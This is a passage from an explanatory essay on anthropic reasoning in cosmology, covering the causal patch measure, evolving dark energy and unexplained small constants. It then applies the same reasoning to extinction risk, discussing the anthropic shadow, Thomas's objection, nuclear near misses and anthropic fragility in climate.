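Sorini and colleagues doubt the motivation for the causal patch measure because distant galaxies that can never exchange signals may each have observers. Bousso and colleagues defend it by noting that the older method of counting observers per unit of ordinary matter gives absurd results in an eternally inflating universe. This objection to the older method doesn't depend on the cosmological constant, so it is the right kind of argument for choosing a measure. If physicists instead choose the measure that fits the observed constant, they can no longer count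 the fit as a success.

The difficulty also arises for dark matter. *Axiverse Lampposts* (2026), which applies the causal patch to dark matter abundance, identifies the anthropic weight as the main difficulty because this weight requires both a measure and assumptions about astrophysics.

### If dark energy changes over time

All of this assumes that dark energy, the cause of the accelerating expansion, is constant. Recent results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a large survey of galaxies, suggest that it may be weakening. *Falsifiable anthropic model from the string landscape* (Huang, 2026) combines DESI's second data release with supernovae and the cosmic microwave background, and finds a 2.7σ preference for one family of models with changing dark energy over a cosmological constant. This evidence is not yet decisive. *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic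 an evolving dark energy* (Macpherson and Valogiannis, 2026) simulates 20 observers in a lumpy universe with a true cosmological constant, and one of them infers a change like DESI's.

If the change is real, the density we measure is not a constant of nature, and Weinberg's argument for a flat prior does not directly apply to it. Murai and Takahashi (2025), in *Why $w \ne -1$?*, treat this density as the sum of a negative cosmological constant and the energy of an axion, a very light field that string theory predicts in large numbers. They take the upper limit on dark energy to be 2,306 times the observed density, the top of Sorini and colleagues' 68% range. If the axion's decay constant, which sets how far the field can roll, is at the Planck scale, the predicted density spreads over the whole allowed range and the observed value remains surprisingly small. If the decay constant is ten times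 smaller, values near the observed one become likely.

Murai and Takahashi consider only universes whose observers see acceleration lasting until the present. Huang objects that this assumes part of what needs explaining, that matter and dark energy have similar densities today. He instead weights each universe by the time available to observers, from the formation of large galaxies until the combined potential energy of the axion and the negative constant falls below zero. This is typically a few tens of billions of years, since these universes eventually collapse. The chance that matter makes up between 10% and 90% of the total density is then 43%, or between 31% and 48% if the period ends at some other point before the collapse. The weight falls gradually as the period gets shorter, so the model explains the value we observe without placing us near a sharp cutoff.

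### Constants far from any edge

Other constants are much smaller than observers need. Banks, Dine and Gorbatov, in *Is There A String Theory Landscape?*, give the example of the strong CP angle, which measures how differently the strong nuclear force could treat matter and antimatter. It could be anything up to about 3, but experiments show that it is below 10^-9. Nobody knows of a reason observers would need it to be so small, and under a flat prior the chance of a value that small is about 3 in 10 billion. Similarly, observers need the proton to survive for about 10^16 years, but experiments show that it lasts at least 10^34. Banks and colleagues add the masses of the heavier quarks and of the electron's heavier relatives, which are also small for no apparent anthropic reason.

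These examples count against the wider picture of a landscape in which most constants take random values, because random values should not be this small without selection. Something else must explain the small values, and it might explain other small constants too. The examples do not contradict the principle itself, which makes no prediction for a constant without a boundary.

Symmetry is the natural candidate explanation. Banks and colleagues consider the possibility that, in most vacua with quarks light enough for nuclear physics, a symmetry might keep the quarks light and could also make the CP angle small. They think this is unlikely, because the fluxes that create so many vacua also tend to break symmetries. In a toy example with 10^200 vacua, only about one in 10^100 keeps any symmetry of this kind. The long life of the proton is easier to explain if there are no new particles up to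 very high energies, but observers could exist without such a gap. The friendly neighbourhood helps by keeping the dimensionless couplings from varying, but it does not explain why some of them are tiny.

### Could any observation refute the principle?

A theorist who already knows the observed value of a constant can often find a boundary near it. Examples include the boundary that Bousso and colleagues use for Q and the earlier practice of counting only haloes like the Milky Way's. Priors can also be adjusted to fit the observed value. Sorini and colleagues show that a prior proportional to Λ^(-0.75) raises the chance of a value as low as ours from 0.5% to 39%. This prior has a plausible form, since it is flat in the energy scale whose fourth power gives the cosmological constant. But it treats zero as special and excludes negative values, which string theory appears to allow. Sorini and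 colleagues also warn against choosing a prior because it gives the right result.

The best defence is that Weinberg derived his limit before the constant was measured, and the constant could have turned out far too small for the limit to explain. Bousso and colleagues add that a force inferred from one boundary can sometimes be checked against another boundary or against theory.

Ellis and Smolin (2009), in *The weak anthropic principle and the landscape of string theory*, argue that anthropic predictions are usually impossible to falsify because they depend on assumptions about other universes that we cannot observe. They found one exception. Suppose the landscape has infinitely many habitable vacua with a negative cosmological constant but only finitely many with a positive one. A vacuum chosen at random from these would almost certainly have a negative constant, provided the anthropic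 weights stay between fixed positive bounds. In 2009 the evidence pointed to such a landscape, with about 10^500 positive vacua and apparently infinitely many negative ones. Since the observed value is positive, physicists would have to give up either the landscape or the anthropic reasoning.

Ellis and Smolin stressed that the count could change. Their bounds on the weights are also a stronger assumption than they seem. If cosmic history produces most of the negative vacua extremely rarely, even infinitely many of them could hold only a small share of observers. Evolving dark energy offers another reply. In the models of Murai and Takahashi and of Huang, the constant is negative, and the axion's energy makes the total positive. These models therefore fit the landscape's prediction of a negative constant, which Ellis and Smolin thought would remain a problem even if dark energy evolved.

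Even if their argument succeeded, it would refute random selection from that landscape, not the principle of living dangerously, because it counts vacua on either side of zero and does not use an edge. The principle is that we should find a value near the boundary if certain conditions hold. This follows from the definition of the distribution, so a measurement cannot refute it and can only show that one of the conditions fails. The missing fermions in the original Higgs model showed this for one choice of boundary, and a 0.5% chance for the cosmological constant, if it holds up, would show it for the flat prior combined with counting by mass. Observations could also undermine the multiverse that the principle needs. Universes that form by tunnelling should have negatively curved space, so a clear measurement of positive curvature would count against a multiverse formed this way.

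The claim that constants in our universe generally lie near their anthropic limits would be easier to test, because it concerns many constants at once. If five constants had independent flat priors and sharp limits, the chance of all five falling below a tenth of their limits would be one in 100,000. But such a test needs several constants whose priors physicists can justify without looking at the measured values. So far they have one good candidate, the cosmological constant, and a disputed one, the Higgs mass parameter.

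## The same form of reasoning in arguments about extinction risk

Physicists weight a prior over constants of nature by the number of observers, and the same method works for disasters. To estimate how dangerous our planet is, we can multiply how common each level of danger is by the share of planets that survive it long enough to produce observers. In both cases the evidence is biased by an observation selection effect, because only situations that contain observers can be observed.

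### Survival as evidence of safety

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years does not show that catastrophes capable of ending it are rare, because observers always find that their own planet has survived so far, however frequent disasters are. In their example, vacuum decay sterilises a typical region of space every 10,000 years, and ours has been extremely lucky.

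They therefore looked for evidence that does not depend on our own survival. Other planets and stars provide it for most of the catastrophes they considered. If cosmic rays could set off a reaction that turned planets into black holes, some of the planets around us should already be black holes, but all of them are intact. This test does not work for vacuum decay, because its bubble expands at the speed of light and nobody can see it before it arrives.

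For vacuum decay they used the date when the Earth formed, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If decay strikes at random with an average wait of τ, a region of space survives to time t with probability e^(−t/τ). A planet that forms at time t_p and needs a further time t_o to produce observers lasts long enough with probability

e^(−(t_p + t_o)/τ) = e^(−t_p/τ) × e^(−t_o/τ)

The second factor does not depend on when the planet formed, so the unknown time that evolution takes does not affect the result. The first factor favours planets that formed early, and the shorter τ is, the more unusual it is for a planet to form as late as ours did. Tegmark and Bostrom ruled out a τ below 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, and below 1.1 billion years at 99.9%.

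Tegmark and Bostrom initially applied this argument to other catastrophes as well. Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected that an asteroid cannot destroy a planet that has yet to form. If the danger begins only once a planet exists, early and late planets have the same chance of survival, so we cannot infer the risk from the formation date. Kent withdrew the comment two days later. In a revised paper of the same date, Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent for spotting loopholes and based their bound on vacuum decay, which also destroys the places where later planets would have formed.

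The bound does not cover nuclear war or engineered diseases. It covers particle accelerators only to the extent that nature produces the same collisions more often. Tegmark and Bostrom took natural collisions to be at least 1,000 times as likely to cause a disaster, which limits the risk from accelerators to 10^-12 per year. Kent pointed out that on the most cautious assumptions the ratio is only ten, which would raise the limit to 10^-10.

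### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the argument to disasters that humanity might survive. Let P be the probability of a catastrophe in some period and Q the probability that humanity survives it. A planet that still has observers either had no catastrophe, with probability 1 − P, or had one and survived, with probability PQ. The share of surviving planets with a catastrophe in their past is therefore

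PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

For P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, the probability inferred from the record is 1/11, so the true probability is 5.5 times as high. This supposed underestimate is called the anthropic shadow. The ratio of the true probability to the inferred one grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record should give us no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

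The selection bias should mainly affect hazards that we know about from traces on Earth, such as supervolcanic eruptions. Nobody could find the crater of a 100 km asteroid that hit the Earth within the last million years, because humans would not have survived the impact. The bias is smaller for exploding stars, which astronomers can count in other galaxies.

Neither this paper nor Tegmark and Bostrom's cites Arkani-Hamed and colleagues. The arguments share a form with the principle of living dangerously, but there is no sign that they came from it.

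### Thomas's objection

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The figure of 1/11 is the frequency that survivors should expect to find if they already know that P is 0.5. What they need is the reverse, an estimate of P from the frequency they have found. Suppose that n periods contained k eruptions, none of them fatal. The probability of this record is proportional to

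P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k

The last factor is the same for every P, so it does not affect which P fits best. The best fit is the observed frequency, k/n, as it would be for a coin that landed heads k times in n tosses.

Suppose a planet's record shows ten eruptions in 110 periods, and we compare P = 1/2 with P = 1/11. Among planets that survive, this record favours 1/2 by about 800,000 to 1, because survivors with P = 1/11 would typically find only one eruption in their past. But a planet with P = 1/11 is about 3 × 10^24 times as likely to survive 110 periods as one with P = 1/2. The two effects together favour 1/11 by nearly 4 × 10^18 to 1. Thomas argues that the anthropic shadow comes from considering only the first effect.

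He also imagines a Martian whose existence does not depend on Earth's volcanoes. The Martian would treat Earth's long survival as evidence that dangerous eruptions are rare. A human with the same records has the same evidence, even though the human could never have observed a fatal eruption.

Selection effects often make evidence worthless. If someone fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only large fish, the catch is no evidence about small fish, because the size of the holes doesn't depend on what lives in the pond. But if someone had designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the large holes would be evidence that the pond has no small ones. Our existence is more like the net designed for the pond, because whether we exist depends on how dangerous the planet is.

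On this view, our survival is also legitimate evidence about vacuum decay. Thomas calculates from 13.7 billion years of survival that the average time before decay is more than 4.5 billion years, at 95% confidence. This is more reassuring than the lower bound of 2.5 billion years that Tegmark and Bostrom got by setting survival aside.

### How the answer depends on counting observers

Thomas assumes that we should start from the chance of a disaster on this planet, knowing that it is ours. Other approaches start from an observer who does not yet know who or where they are, so the result depends on which observers we count.

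Imagine a universe with a million planets. Either all are safe, or all are risky and only one in 1,000 survives to the present. The two possibilities start out equally likely, and we then learn that our planet has survived. Suppose also that a surviving planet has as many people after the dangerous period as before it.

| Starting point | Odds that the planets are safe |
|---|---|
| The chance that this particular planet survives | 1,000 to 1 |
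| Universes with more observers are more likely to be ours | 1,000 to 1 |
| We are a random observer from any period | 500 to 1 |
| We are a random observer from the present | 1 to 1 |

The anthropic shadow appears only in the last row. Both universes contain present-day observers, all of whom find that their planet has survived, so survival is no evidence either way. This result requires leaving out everyone who lived earlier, and a universe large enough for some planets to survive even if all are risky. The measure problem in cosmology is a version of the same difficulty with infinitely many observers.

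Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, defends a narrow count of this kind. He includes only people who can understand the argument, and they have existed for about 50 years. His conclusion depends mostly on this choice, which no fact about volcanoes or the climate supports. Thomas admits that his starting point is controversial too, but he argues that ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on what someone would believe if they had no idea who they were.

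### Nuclear near misses

Some writers apply the anthropic shadow to nuclear war. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina, and a single switch kept one of its nuclear bombs from detonating. In 1962 an officer on a Soviet submarine near Cuba opposed firing a nuclear torpedo. In 1980 an explosion in Arkansas threw a nine-megaton warhead out of its silo, and in 1995 a scientific rocket launched from Norway set off a Russian missile alert. If each incident had an even chance of leading to nuclear war, only one world in 16 would have escaped all four. According to this argument, if many worlds exist, most have had a nuclear war, and we see none in our past because the worlds that escaped have far more people.

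Suppose that 95% of worlds have had a war that killed 95% of their population. The other 5% of worlds would contain 51% of the people still alive, so it would not be surprising to find ourselves in one of them. If only 5% of worlds had had such a war, 99.7% of people would live in a world without one. The absence of war therefore still favours the lower risk, by about 2 to 1. If we instead compare the chances that our own world would avoid war, the ratio is 19 to 1. Selection can weaken the evidence for low risk that survival provides, but in this example it doesn't reverse it.

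The near misses are themselves evidence of danger, and would be for Thomas's Martian too. How much they should worry us depends on how likely each incident was to lead to war. The even chance is only an assumption, and better estimates have to come from studying the details of weapons and chains of command rather than from counting worlds.

It would also be a mistake to expect selection to keep us safe in future. A commenter on *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (akarlin, 2025) compares this kind of reasoning to believing in a God-given power that "systematically protects our civilization from extinction".

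### What pulls observers towards danger

The dispute over counting disappears if safe and risky planets both exist and we know how many there are of each. Suppose that all safe planets survive but only one in 1,000 risky ones does. If there are a million of each, a million safe planets and 1,000 risky ones survive, so observers on safe planets outnumber those on risky ones by 1,000 to 1. If risky planets are instead a million times as common as safe ones, 1,000 risky planets survive for every safe one, and observers on risky planets are the majority by 1,000 to 1. In both cases, selection reduces the ratio of risky to safe planets by a factor of 1,000, so most observers are on risky planets only if the prior favours those planets by more than 1,000 to 1.

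The strength of that pull is the multiverse force again. If sterilising catastrophes strike at an average rate μ, a planet survives for a time T with probability e^(−μT). Let the number of planets per factor of ten in μ grow as μ^p. The distribution that observers see is then proportional to

μ^p × e^(−μT)

and the average rate is p/T. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so p = 1 gives one catastrophe every 4.5 billion years. With p = 10, each doubling of the danger makes planets about 1,000 times as common, but the average is still only one catastrophe every 450 million years. To put typical observers on a planet with a catastrophe every 10,000 years, p would have to be about 450,000. A prior can make our past very lucky without making a random natural catastrophe likely in the next few centuries.

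### Anthropic fragility

Turchin agrees that the wait for a natural catastrophe is probably long. If a sterilising event has a half-life of 100 million years, the Earth has survived 45 half-lives, which had a chance of about 1 in 3.5 × 10^13. With a half-life of 10 million years, the chance falls to about 1 in 10^135. But the shorter half-life reduces our expected future only tenfold, and the risk is still just seven in a million per century.

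He worries that people could trigger an overdue catastrophe, much as a pin bursts an overinflated balloon. He calls this anthropic fragility. It requires a probable catastrophe that we have escaped only by luck, and a slowly changing quantity that triggers it on reaching some threshold. Human activity must also be moving that quantity towards the threshold in an unprecedented way, and we must be unable to tell where the threshold is because of observation selection.

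This is the closest parallel to the principle of living dangerously, because it places observers near a limit. It also needs the same kind of prior. Suppose that sterilising events halve the number of habitable planets every 100 million years in one universe and every 200 million in another. If both started with equally many planets, the second would now have about six million times as many survivors (Turchin's figure of 500 million is a slip), so we should expect to be in the safer one. Turchin replies that every habitable planet may face some minimum level of danger. He also suggests that risky planets could be common enough to outnumber safe ones even among survivors, which is possible, but nobody has the data to show it.

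Turchin's main example is runaway warming. One simulation of ocean-covered planets found a second stable climate with an average temperature of 57°C, compared with about 15°C on Earth today. Turchin takes 15 to 45 degrees of warming as the ordinary estimate of the tipping point and divides it by ten to allow for fragility, which gives a threshold that warming could reach this century. The division is hard to justify because it assumes that cutting the planet's expected lifetime tenfold also cuts the distance to the threshold tenfold, and nothing in the selection argument connects the two.

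Whether past luck implies present fragility depends on why the planet survived. A tank that survives a dozen battles because every shell missed is as strong as it was before the first. An aircraft that flies home full of holes has also been lucky, but it may break up on landing. Turchin partly accepts this point, since he does not count asteroid impacts as a case of fragility. To show that the climate is like the damaged aircraft, he needs to explain physically how strain built up in it.

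The Earth's history is evidence against a very low threshold for runaway warming. About 55 million years ago, the planet warmed by perhaps 8 degrees, from a climate already hotter than today's, and later cooled again. Turchin discounts this episode because runaway warming would have left nobody to study it. On Thomas's reasoning, we should give it the same weight as evidence that a Martian would.

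If the threshold is a fixed temperature, selection even makes the record more reassuring. Every planet that has exceeded its threshold has already lost its observers, so our threshold must be above the highest temperature Earth has reached. A prior that favours low thresholds would put ours just above that past maximum, not just above the present temperature. Turchin's better argument is that conditions have changed. Carbon dioxide is now rising unusually fast, and more frozen methane may have built up under the sea floor. These reasons for caution would be equally strong if selection had played no part in our past.

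### Nearness to a limit and imminent danger

The claims that a quantity is near a limit, that we have been lucky, and that disaster is likely soon each need their own evidence, though it is easy to move from one to the next without it.

A cosmological constant near its anthropic limit poses no danger to us. The limit concerns whether galaxies could form, and ours formed long ago. If the constant really is constant, it will not drift across the limit, and nobody can change it. "Dangerously" refers to how few of the possible values would have allowed us to exist.

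A vacuum near the edge of instability is different because it can decay without any change in the constants, but it will not necessarily decay soon. In the Higgs calculation, reducing the size of the negative coupling by a tenth makes the expected wait for decay more than a million times longer. A vacuum within 10% of the edge can therefore still be likely to last millions of times the present age of the universe.

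A climate near a tipping point could be dangerous soon, even if it would have stayed stable for millions of years on its own, because people can push it past that point. The danger depends on where the tipping point is and how fast we are approaching it, and we can learn that only from the physics of the climate.
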